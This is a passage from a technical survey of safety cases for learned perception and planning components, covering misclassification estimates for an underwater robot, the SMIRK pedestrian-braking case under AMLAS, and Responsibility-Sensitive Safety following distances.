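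Errors within a region can be extremely rare, so simple random sampling would seldom find one. The method instead uses multi-level splitting, which sets a series of thresholds that lead towards an error. If one sample in ten passes each threshold, the probability of passing 18 thresholds is 10⁻¹⁸, and the method can estimate this without drawing 10¹⁸ samples. At 6.74 seconds per region, 25,000 regions of CIFAR-10 take about 47 hours.

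| Network | Test error | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

Adversarial training means training on pictures altered to fool the network. On CIFAR-10 it almost doubled the test error but cut the estimated pmi by more than two thirds, so a team that looked only at test error would choose a different network from a team that looked only at pmi. The right choice depends on whether the altered pictures in the regions resemble anything the camera will record.

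The MNIST estimates are harder to accept, because the normally trained network's pmi is 50 times lower than its test error. The estimate uses 70,000 regions, the same as the number of pictures in the whole set, and 60,000 of those pictures are training pictures. Most of the regions therefore presumably surround digits the network has already learned. Reconstruction may also make the digits cleaner and easier to read.

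The result also depends heavily on the details of the method. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version that divides the compressed space into cells and examines the 170,000 most probable ones. For an MNIST network with the same training and test error, it reports an estimated pmi of 3.65%, 77 times the later figure. No confidence interval in either paper covers a difference that large. A safety case that used either number would need a side claim explaining why that version of the method is the right one.

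Dong and colleagues also checked the method where brute force is possible, on a decision-tree model with 11 inputs that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The method's result agreed with the result from 100,000 simple random samples. This supports the sampling and the arithmetic in low dimensions, but it cannot test the compression of pictures.

### From a hazard to a tolerable error rate

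The underwater vehicle is a small BlueROV2 robot with a stereo camera, sonar and a speed sensor. It must follow a route, find and inspect objects such as pipelines, keep a safe distance from them and return to a docking cage. The work is part of the University of Liverpool's *SOLITUDE* project, which planned demonstrations on two real vehicles. The British defence ministry's research laboratory funded the project. In the paper, the vehicle operates in a simulated wave tank, where a YOLO network detects six kinds of object, including pipes, gas tanks and the docking cage.

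The safety analysis starts with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a technique from the chemical industry. Experts combine each flow of material, or in this case data, with guide words such as "too late", "no value" and "wrong value" to find out what could go wrong. For data passing from the object detector to the path planner, one cause of a "wrong value" is misclassification. The consequences can include erratic navigation, an unsafe distance to an object and a collision. The study also proposes mitigations, including acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier and a larger distance when the classifier is uncertain. A companion paper, *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), analyses the vehicle at three levels and identifies guide words, causes and mitigations specific to machine learning.

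Dong and colleagues then arrange the causes and consequences in a fault tree. The event to avoid, such as the loss of a safe distance, is at the top, and basic failures, such as a misclassification, are at the bottom. An "or" gate means any one of several failures is enough to cause the event above it, so their small probabilities roughly add up. An "and" gate means all of them must happen, so their probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. Engineers can calculate upwards from known failure rates to the probability of the top event, or downwards from a tolerable risk to the error rate each component may have.

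In an example of the downward calculation with invented numbers, the operator accepts the loss of a safe distance in 1 of 10,000 approaches, or 0.0001. Control faults account for 0.00002 and position errors for 0.00003, which leaves 0.00005 for the detector. A misclassification is dangerous only if the sonar also fails to warn, which happens in 1 of 100 approaches. The tolerable probability of misclassification is therefore 0.00005 / 0.01 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

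A classifier with the figures from the Siemens example would meet this limit using the printed bound of 0.0049, but not using the 0.0088 that follows from the paper's formula and variance. The limit also depends on the "and" gate. If the sonar fails half the time the camera does, perhaps because sand covers the pipe and hides it from both, the tolerable probability falls from 0.5% to 0.01%.

Dong and colleagues give no such limit for the vehicle itself, but they discuss several principles for setting one. British practice requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, while French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the underwater vehicle, they recommend a comparison with human divers and operators of remotely controlled robots. They note that data on how often these people fail may be lacking, and urge manufacturers and operators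 to start collecting it.

### The claim inside the safety case

The safety case uses Claims-Arguments-Evidence and extends the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues. Its top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The argument replaces this with the claim that the vehicle meets all its safety requirements, and adds a side claim that the requirements are complete and valid. The fault tree divides the numerical requirements among the components, with a side claim that the fault tree is adequate.

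For the object detector, the argument splits again into four functions: classifying an object when it first comes into view, locating it, detecting it in time and tracking it afterwards. Only the classification branch is developed down to the evidence. Its central claim is that the pmi is below a required value, with a stated confidence. Four branches support the four steps of the calculation, and every assumption appears as a side claim that someone has to justify for the particular application.

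This structure makes it easy to see where a defeater would apply. For instance, the 1.8% test error in the Siemens example counts against the side claim about how the network performs in empty cells. But three of the detector's four functions remain undeveloped, and the earlier cases suggest that these functions matter a great deal. The simulated car stopped at altered stop signs because its tracker kept them in memory, and the shuttle's safety depends on the number of consecutive images in which its detector misses the person.

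To estimate the pmi for the vehicle, Dong and colleagues compressed each colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels into eight numbers. They left out pictures that show more than one object, although an inspection robot will often see a pipe and a tank together. The paper plots the pmi as curves that settle as the number of sampled regions grows. There is no required value to compare these estimates with, so the case does not establish whether the vehicle is safe enough.

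Adversarial training lowered the vehicle's estimated pmi, but it also reduced the detector's mean average precision on test images from 0.917 to 0.854, where 1 is a perfect score.

A second case study used a physical ground robot called Jackal, which had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced accuracy much more in this study. Mean average precision fell from 0.988 to 0.801, and for one-way signs it fell from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues describe reliability as the product of robustness and generalisability, meaning how well the network handles new inputs. They conclude that adversarial training can make a detector less reliable overall if accuracy falls too far. Training the robot's network only for robustness could therefore make the robot less safe.

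### Data from actual use

The method assumes that the recorded data represent the operational profile. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption often fails, because developers usually collect similar numbers of pictures of every class so that the network learns them all. They say engineers can correct the data afterwards by giving common situations more weight, adding simulated pictures or using records from similar products. These corrections need no human labels, since the profile describes only how often inputs occur. The vehicle can also update the profile during operation and check for sudden changes.

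Reweighting works only for conditions already in the data, so it cannot account for a half-buried pipe if none was recorded. The underwater images come from a simulator, so the estimated profile describes the simulated tank. As with TaxiNet, the profile also depends on how the vehicle moves, so a new controller or planner would require a new estimate.

### One true label per cell

The assumption that each cell has one correct label relies on r-separation, which means that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest distance between images from different classes in four standard datasets, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10, and the CIFAR-10 distance is about seven times the radius that robustness researchers normally use. Yang and colleagues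 also proved that a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists for any data separated in this way.

Yang and colleagues did have to set aside a few examples. One set of 73,257 pictures of house numbers contained a very noisy picture and another that appeared twice with different labels. They also point out that they measured finite, quite clean collections, and that pictures from different classes may lie closer together in the full distribution.

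A moving camera will record such pictures. As the vehicle approaches a pipe, the pipe enters the view a few pixels at a time, so the correct answer changes from "nothing" to "pipe" between two almost identical frames. The safety case counts the frame in which an object first becomes large enough to classify. If "nothing" is one of the possible answers, this frame is very close to the border between two classes, where the assumption is weakest.

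Dong and colleagues propose re-estimating r as new labelled data arrive and redrawing the cells when r changes. If a cell is found to contain two labels, they cautiously set its error rate to 1. This protects the estimate only where labelled data reveal the conflict.

### Noise that fills a region evenly

Within each region, the method assumes that all inputs are equally likely. Dong and colleagues argue that inputs so similar differ only by noise, but they call this a conjecture that a safety case must justify. The regions are not always small. For CIFAR-10, each colour value can change by up to 0.1, or about 25 of the 255 brightness steps.

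Uniform noise is also a poor model of changing light. When random noise alters 3,072 colour values independently, the chance that all of them become brighter is 2⁻³⁰⁷², or about 1 in 10⁹²⁵. Sampling will therefore in practice never produce the uniform brightening that occurs whenever a vehicle rises towards the surface. For one MNIST digit, Dong and colleagues estimate that only about 6 in 10¹⁹ of the inputs in its region are misclassified. That estimate applies only to random noise and can't be used to predict errors caused by silt, shadows or a scratched lens.

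Measures of this kind belong to a field called probabilistic robustness. Instead of requiring the same output for every small change, they ask how likely the output is to stay the same. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines it for an input x and a radius γ as

PR(x, γ) = P( f(x′) = f(x) ),

where x′ comes from a stated distribution of inputs within γ of x. The formula compares the network with its own earlier answer, so the "dog" classifier gets a perfect score here too. A safety case still has to replace f(x) with the correct label.

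The stated distribution is the difficult part. *PROVEN* (2018), an early method, extends worst-case proofs to give probabilistic certificates, but only for noise with known properties, such as Gaussian noise. Later methods that Zhao surveys cover rotations and shifts of the image. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses the problem more directly with a conservative estimate for when the distribution is unknown. For networks that output numbers, such as distances, *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a simple measure that suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on the mean squared error under a given amount of noise.

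Other recent work tries to improve networks by this standard. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that training networks to be robust to most changes, rather than all, reduces the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In early 2025, Zhao found no benchmark for probabilistic robustness and no adversarial training method designed for it. *PRBench* (2025) has since provided a benchmark, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) addresses the training problem.

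These advances concern the network alone. Zhao, who also worked on the underwater vehicle, says that how to link them rigorously to system-level claims is an open research question, and calls for end-to-end case studies. For each application, someone must choose the right measure of failure, make the distribution of disturbances match actual use, count only errors that can cause a system failure, and carry the uncertainty of every estimate through to the final claim.

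### Pictures that fail together

The definition of pmi treats successive inputs as independent, but errors in a video tend to come in runs, as they did with TaxiNet. Dong and colleagues avoid much of this problem by counting only the frame in which each object first comes into view.

How much any remaining dependence matters is clear from Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They describe a system with two numbers: the probability x that it fails any one test, and the probability c that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is

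(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − c)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

Suppose a system must fail less than once in 10,000 uses. If tests are independent, about 46,050 tests without a failure show with 99% confidence that it meets this requirement, because a system that fails once in 10,000 uses on average would pass them all only 1% of the time. This calculation gives very different results when failures come in runs.

| Chance that a failure follows a failure | Chance of passing all 46,050 tests |
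|---|---|
| 0.0001 (independent tests) | 1% |
| 0.9 | 63% |
| 0.99 | 95% |
| 1 | 99.99% |

In the last row, more tests don't help, since every test repeats the result of the first. Salako and Zhao also consider an assessor who thinks that tests are probably independent but gives a 5% probability to positive dependence. In the most cautious analysis consistent with those beliefs, confidence in the system first rises with each success, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. A very long series of successes can mean that the tests were all equally easy or that the test procedure failed to detect errors.

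*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that assuming that tests are independent can make almost no difference or too much to ignore, depending on the details of the assessment. Objects that the underwater vehicle inspects on the same dive share the same water, light and camera, so a hundred of them may provide little more evidence than a few. Testers would need many dives in different conditions to support the safety claim.

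## SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system with a published safety case

SMIRK is a research system that brakes a simulated car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. A group of Swedish companies and researchers built it so they could publish a complete safety case for its learned component, along with the code and data. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the case in enough detail to follow a requirement from the hazard to the test result. The team tested whether the detector finds people of different sizes, in different poses and clothing, at the distances where the car has to brake. Unlike the case for the underwater vehicle, the SMIRK case does not rest on measurements of local robustness.

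### The six stages of AMLAS

The case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage has a Goal Structuring Notation template for its part of the argument, and the completed templates form the component's safety case.

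| Stage | What the team does | Main products |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which system safety requirements the component must meet | Requirements stated in terms of the vehicle and its surroundings |
| 2. Requirements | Translates these into measurable requirements on the model | Performance and robustness requirements, and a review of them |
| 3. Data | Specifies and collects relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | Separate sets for development, internal tests and verification |
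| 4. Learning | Trains and compares models | The chosen model, a log of design decisions, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data that played no part in its development | Verification results |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model in the system and tests them together | Integration test results and a log of expected errors |

The first two stages turn system safety requirements into requirements on the component. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) use stop signs as an example. They start with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps based on a careful human driver, and the number of signs a car passes in that distance. The camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance then determine how many frames need a correct detection. Stage 1 ends with the requirement that the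 detector finds the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Stage 2 converts this requirement, along with limits on false detections and position errors, into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Paterson and colleagues explain these steps but show no calculation for either number.

AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given. This is an explicit assumption in the stage 1 argument, and the safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify it.

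Researchers have also applied AMLAS to a satellite system that detects wildfires and to the AI Clinician, which recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report that hospitals that began using an AI system for prostate cancer diagnosis met hazards the original analysis had missed, so the team had to revisit stage 1. The method has influenced guidance for British defence and healthcare. According to *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy also offers a prototype software tool that assembles the safety case as a team works through the stages.

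AMLAS was written mainly for supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to components that learn by trial and error, using a delivery vehicle as the example. The reward used to train the vehicle also affects which situations the vehicle explores, so the data and learning stages may overlap. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which deals with the driving model SimLingo, still lists AMLAS among recent methods.

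### Two hazards on a simple road

SMIRK assists a human driver. A radar detects objects ahead and calculates the time to collision, assuming the car and the object keep their speed and direction. If this time is below 4 seconds, a YOLO network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, and neither an anomaly detector nor a set of simple rules rejects the detection, the car brakes as hard as it can.

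The team identified two hazards in a workshop. In the first, SMIRK misses a pedestrian, which can easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. In the second, called ghost braking, SMIRK brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. This can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract the braking.

The operational design domain is deliberately minimal. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

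The system safety requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" addresses missed pedestrians and the "only if" addresses ghost braking. In stage 2, the team turned this into two requirements on the recognition component. It must identify pedestrians whenever the time to collision is below 4 seconds, and it must reject false detections that do not resemble its training data. Numerical requirements make these more precise:

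- It identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces at most one false detection per 1,000 pictures (0.1%) within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive pictures, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once.
- It places pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.
- It processes at least 10 pictures per second.

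The 80 metres fit the 4-second limit, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in that time. The fourth requirement addresses runs of misses, which determine whether the shuttle in the first section stops in time. However, it limits only the share of sequences with several misses, not the length of a run. The 1% of sequences that may fail could all come from one person whom the detector always misses.

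### Ghost braking from hazard to test result

To test the requirement on false detections, the team generated images of people and objects in a commercial simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC. They used eight human figures and five basic shapes, including a cylinder, a cone and a cube. The development data contained three of the figures and the cylinder. The other figures and shapes appeared only in the test sets, so the tests measured how the component handles people and objects it has not seen before.

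The team set the detector's confidence threshold so that false detections on the development data stayed below the 0.1% limit by a safety margin. The rate still reached 0.42% on the internal test data and 0.21% on the verification data, so the detector alone fails the requirement.

The anomaly detector makes up for this. It is an autoencoder, like the one that compressed pictures for the underwater vehicle. It was trained on the development data, so it should reconstruct inputs that resemble that data well and other inputs badly. SMIRK rejects a detection if the average squared difference between the input and its reconstruction exceeds 0.004.

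The team first gave the autoencoder the whole picture. This showed promise for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone in the picture changed the result too little because the background dominated. The final version receives only the area around the detected object, stretched to the typical proportions of a pedestrian. The autoencoder is unreliable at close range, so SMIRK switches it off within 10 metres. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it continues to do so regardless of later pictures.

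With this filter, false detections on the verification data fell to 0.015%, and none of the rest were basic shapes. The team also ran 13 simulated drives towards such shapes, then repeated them with slight random changes, and the car never braked in any of them.

### The road worker whom the filter rejects

The filter also affects the other requirements, as the verification results show.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With filter |
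|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-picture sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row shows correct detections as a share of all pictures. Some pictures have no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only about 96.3%. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres, and the slowest picture took 52 milliseconds to process, so the component also meets the last two requirements.

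Borg and colleagues conclude that the component with the filter meets every requirement, but the last row of the table contradicts this. The requirement as written allows 1% of sequences to contain two or more misses, and 2.3% did. In the published results, Borg and colleagues compare the 2.3% with a limit of 3% and don't explain the change. The misses also cluster, because fewer than 0.4% of sequences would contain two or more if misses were independent.

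Within 80 metres, the filter removed 307 false detections but caused 2,762 additional misses. All of these misses occurred within 50 metres, and 2,546 involved one figure, a male road worker. The published results list him under "males", but he is the only adult man in the verification data. Each figure appears in the same set of scenarios, so these misses amount to about 9% of the worker's pictures within 50 metres, which is above the 7% limit. The overall rate stays below the limit because the filter rarely rejects the other two figures, a businesswoman and a child.

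The development data contained no road worker, so the filter may have worked as designed. An unfamiliar person and an unfamiliar object can both produce a large reconstruction error. Because rejections are permanent, a single bad image can prevent SMIRK from braking for that person. The trackers described earlier instead keep a correct detection in memory through later misses.

When SMIRK rejects a detection, it leaves the driver in control. That can be an acceptable fallback if the driver is attentive, but a driverless shuttle with the same filter would run into a pedestrian whose detection it rejected.

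### Robustness to people instead of pixels

Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as performing well on inputs that differ from the training data but are similar to it. The differences can come from the surroundings, such as a flooded road, or from the system, such as a failing sensor. Under SMIRK's robustness requirements, the detector must work throughout the operational design domain and identify upright pedestrians regardless of pose, size and appearance.

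The team checked this by dividing the test pictures into groups, such as near and distant, walking and running, or male and female pedestrians. Two pictures in the same group may differ in almost every pixel. The detector has to be right about both, and a proof of local robustness would not show that it is. But tests on groups cover only the examples they contain. SMIRK's data represent "regardless of appearance" with eight simulated figures, three of them in the verification data, where the comparison of men and women uses one road worker and one businesswoman.

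The component performs worst on people who touch the edge of the picture, usually because they are entering or leaving the camera's view. With the filter, it missed the person in 226 of 1,031 such pictures (22%). Borg and colleagues record this as a known weakness.

Other variation is missing because the requirements exclude it. Hawkins and colleagues give varied lighting as an example of a robustness requirement, but SMIRK's operational design domain fixes the lighting. This is legitimate if something prevents the system from operating at dusk. The early version of the filter might have done so, but the final one processes only the area around the detected object. The word "upright" excludes people who sit or lie on the road, so the defeater about wheelchair users from the first section applies here too.

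Mathematical proof can also cover meaningful changes to an image, such as added fog. Paterson and colleagues warn that local robustness can lose the "semantic meaning" that matters for safety. They suggest a tool called DeepCert, which describes the amount of disturbance by a single number. It can prove that no fog below a certain level makes the network misclassify any picture in the verification set. Engineers still have to relate this number to the fog the vehicle will meet. Borg and colleagues relied on tests alone because they considered formal methods too immature for a network as complex as theirs, which has about 7.5 million parameters.

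### Two collisions and the limits of the simulator

For the system tests, the team chose 25 scenarios with pedestrians from 2,430 possible combinations of position, speed, direction and appearance. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one collision, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead of the car, which slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second.

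Both scenarios count as passed because the requirement is to brake, not to avoid the collision. The second result is still puzzling. The car and the runner approached each other at about 19 metres per second, so SMIRK had about a second to brake. In the first collision, the car must have braked at nearly 4 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate for a second would have slowed it by about 4 metres per second. Borg and colleagues do not discuss the difference, but a late radar warning could explain it, because the test measures only the delay between the warning and the braking.

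The road worker appears in only four of the 25 scenarios. Even if the filter rejected him in one approach out of ten, four tests in a row would all succeed about 66% of the time.

Borg and colleagues describe several limits of their simulation. Nothing appears on the simulated road unless a script puts it there, so the tests provide little evidence about the many real objects that a detector might mistake for a person. Apart from moving clouds, the scenery barely changes. All pedestrians have the same radar signature and all basic shapes share a simpler one, and more realistic signatures might have changed the results. In earlier work, some of the team found that very similar scenarios gave considerably different results in two simulators. Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to a real car but say that the data and deployment stages would change the most. They also warn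 against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### When a safety case can leave out attacks

Borg and colleagues leave out deliberate attacks because ISO 21448 does not cover them. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, instead make this exclusion a step in the argument. Their method starts from a list of known weaknesses of AI systems, such as inaccurate labels or lack of robustness. For each weakness, the team sets goals and derives requirements that it can check with a yes or no.

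Their example is a driverless regional train with a network that marks the track in camera pictures. They divide robustness into malicious and natural changes. The natural ones include sensor noise, poor light, bad weather, dust or droplets on the lens, and objects that partly hide the track. The requirement is

PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition i,

where Dᵢ is a set of test pictures showing condition i, PI is the network's score on them and vᵢ is the lowest acceptable score. A further requirement covers a search for weaknesses that nobody has listed.

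For malicious changes to the input, the only evidence required is an argument that they are irrelevant to this use, approved by a team with expertise in safety, AI and railways. Schnitzer and colleagues justify this by noting that the project's risk analysis found a negligible chance that anyone would create such inputs to manipulate the train, and that researchers disagree about whether testing and training against them helps.

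The first reason is convincing for small changes to individual pixels, because an attacker would need access to the camera's data and could probably use that access to disrupt the train more easily in other ways. It is less convincing for physical objects, which Schnitzer and colleagues include in the same category. Anyone can leave a printed sheet beside an open railway line, and the likelihood can rise as soon as someone publishes a working attack. The second reason could justify relying on a different protection, such as a second sensor, but it does not make an attack less likely or less harmful.

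Excluding attackers is therefore acceptable if the safety case limits its claim to operation without deliberate interference and a separate security analysis covers attacks. The exclusion is easier to defend if closed-loop tests also show that the vehicle stays safe when the network makes the kinds of errors an attack would cause. Developers still need to look for the worst natural inputs, since SMIRK's road worker caused a run of misses without any deliberate interference.

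### Thresholds, confirmation bias and independent checks

One criticism of this approach is that its numerical limits are hard to justify. SMIRK's 93% comes from an example in the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, who say their examples are only for clarification. Borg and colleagues report validating the figure in a feasibility study and in the system tests. These results show that the system can reach 93%, but they don't establish that 93% is safe.

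As with the shuttle, safety depends on how the misses are distributed. A detector that misses the pedestrian in 7% of pictures could miss each pedestrian occasionally, or it could miss one pedestrian in 14 in every picture.

Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics as an open question. Schnitzer and colleagues say that no universal method exists for setting thresholds, and that experts in safety, AI and the application should set each one together. They also warn that fixed limits for a component can create false confidence, because their effect on the whole system may be unclear. Deriving thresholds from the vehicle's motion, as with the shuttle and TaxiNet, gives them a firmer basis where the physics is simple enough.

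Confirmation bias is another risk. A team that writes a safety case wants to support its claim and may look less hard for evidence against it. The AMLAS templates have places for assumptions and justifications, but none for defeaters. The method's main safeguard is independent verification. Paterson and colleagues recommend that verifiers collect difficult but realistic data with an "adversarial mindset". SMIRK's verification used new pedestrian figures but placed them in the same scenarios as before. Borg and colleagues then looked most closely at the child, which they treated as the most troublesome group. Within 80 metres, the component with the filter missed the child in 294 pictures. It missed the road worker in far more, but their published summary of known errors does not mention the road worker.

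The people who checked the safety case were also involved in the project. Engineers from Infotiv, a partner company that had not helped to develop the model, led the verification. But the reviewers who inspected the requirements came from the organisations that wrote the paper. The paper's first three authors, who all worked for the organisations that had developed the model, judged that two of the system tests had passed. Paterson and colleagues cite SMIRK as impartial evidence about AMLAS. This is fair in that SMIRK's authors did not invent AMLAS, but that does not make them impartial about their own system.

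Borg and colleagues reply that anyone can check their work using the published code, data and argument. Their tables do show the problems with the road worker and the 3% limit. But their industrial partners feared liability, so the project removed most of the records of which partner contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the study. Where the law requires a safety case, as under the 2026 United Nations regulation on automated driving, an assessor would need those records to judge how independent the checks were.

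## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and specifications for learned planners

A planner usually works from a description of the scene, such as the positions and speeds of nearby road users. Local robustness is a poor core requirement for a planner because the correct output must change between some nearly identical scenes, as it must for ACAS Xu's advisories. A planner that correctly brakes whenever the gap to the car ahead is less than 40 metres fails a robustness test near that distance, while one that never brakes passes at every distance.

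Robustness requirements can conflict with safety. A car approaching an obstacle near the middle of a wide road should pass on the left if the obstacle is slightly to the right, and on the right if it is slightly to the left. If a robustness requirement allows the steering angle to change only a little when the obstacle's position changes a little, then at some position in between, the car steers straight at the obstacle. To avoid hitting it, the planner has to stop or switch abruptly from one side to the other, and the requirement forbids the switch.

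A driving situation also rarely has a single correct plan. When a car is behind a parked van, waiting and passing may both be acceptable, so a test that compares the planner's output with one right answer would reject good driving. A specification for a planner therefore has to describe the whole set of acceptable plans, though engineers can at least write it in terms of distances, speeds and lanes.

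### Five rules and a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a widely used specification of this kind from Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that test driving alone cannot show that a car is safe enough. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would need to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software.

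No planner can guarantee that its car will never be in an accident. A car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes an accident, and turns the legal duty of care into mathematics. It formalises five common-sense rules:

1. Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you cannot see well.
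5. Prevent an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

The first rule requires a safe following distance. In the worst case, the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still accelerating. The car behind takes a response time ρ to react, then brakes less hard than the car in front. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, a the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, b_min the weakest braking the rear car will then apply, and b_max the hardest braking of the front car. The minimum distance is

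d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. It is enough to compare where the two cars stop. Once their speeds are equal, the front car is always the slower one because it brakes harder, so the gap keeps shrinking until both stand still.

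Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and then brakes at 4, and the front car brakes at 8. In the first half second the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop, while the front car needs 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The minimum distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

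### The proper response and the proof

RSS also specifies a proper response for the rear car when the distance becomes unsafe. During the response time, the car may accelerate at no more than *a*. It must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the distance is safe again. If it has stopped and is still too close, it must not move off.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always responds properly never hits the car in front, provided that the front car brakes no harder than b_max and doesn't reverse. The rear car starts at a safe distance, and the two cars can't collide without first becoming too close. At the moment the distance becomes unsafe, the gap is still just large enough for the worst case, and the proper response is at least as cautious as the worst case assumes. The rear car therefore either regains a safe distance or stops without a collision, and the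 same argument then applies again. As with the envelopes proved safe for ACAS Xu, checking the present situation is therefore enough to cover all future ones.

In traffic, the car works out the proper response to every other vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit. This works only because the responses never contradict each other. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a car between a tailgater and a braking lorry would have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

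RSS also defines a safe lateral distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that two vehicles are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both laterally and longitudinally. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car that drifts towards its neighbour must stop drifting, and a car that closes in from behind must brake. If all road users followed these rules, there would be no collisions.

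RSS does not depend on how the planner works. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a planner that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning), with RSS limiting its commands.

### How much rests on the parameters

The proof holds for any parameter values, but the distance depends heavily on them. The table shows the effect of changing one value in the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
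|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Own braking 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22 m |
| Own braking 2 m/s², as on an icy patch | 96 m |
| Response time 1 second instead of 0.5 | 57 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 65 m |

A developer who assumes the car can brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² can almost halve the required following distance, and the proof is still valid. But if the car manages only 4 m/s² when the car in front brakes hard, it will hit that car, which has already stopped, at about 44 km/h. A safety case that uses RSS therefore needs evidence that the car can always brake as hard as the formula assumes.

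Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of parameter values as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. Assuming that the front car can brake extremely hard covers almost every real car but forces the planner to treat moving traffic as stationary obstacles. They propose that regulators set the values, because the values determine what one road user may assume about another. One example assumes that a person standing in a residential street accelerates at no more than 2 metres per second squared for half a second and then slows down at the same rate, moving at most half a metre in total. A child who keeps running would violate this assumption.

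### Friction, perception and hidden road users

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined RSS in a joint project with Intel, Mobileye's parent company. They confirmed the distance formula for ordinary situations but found that it can fail when the rear car has the better brakes, because it compares only the positions where the cars stop. If the braking values in the example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 and the front car at 4, the formula gives a minimum distance of zero because the rear car stops 12 metres earlier. However, the rear car is faster for the first 1.25 seconds and closes in by 1.9 metres, so it hits the front car if they start less than 1.9 metres apart. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had assumed that the front car always brakes harder. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover cases where the rear car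 brakes harder.

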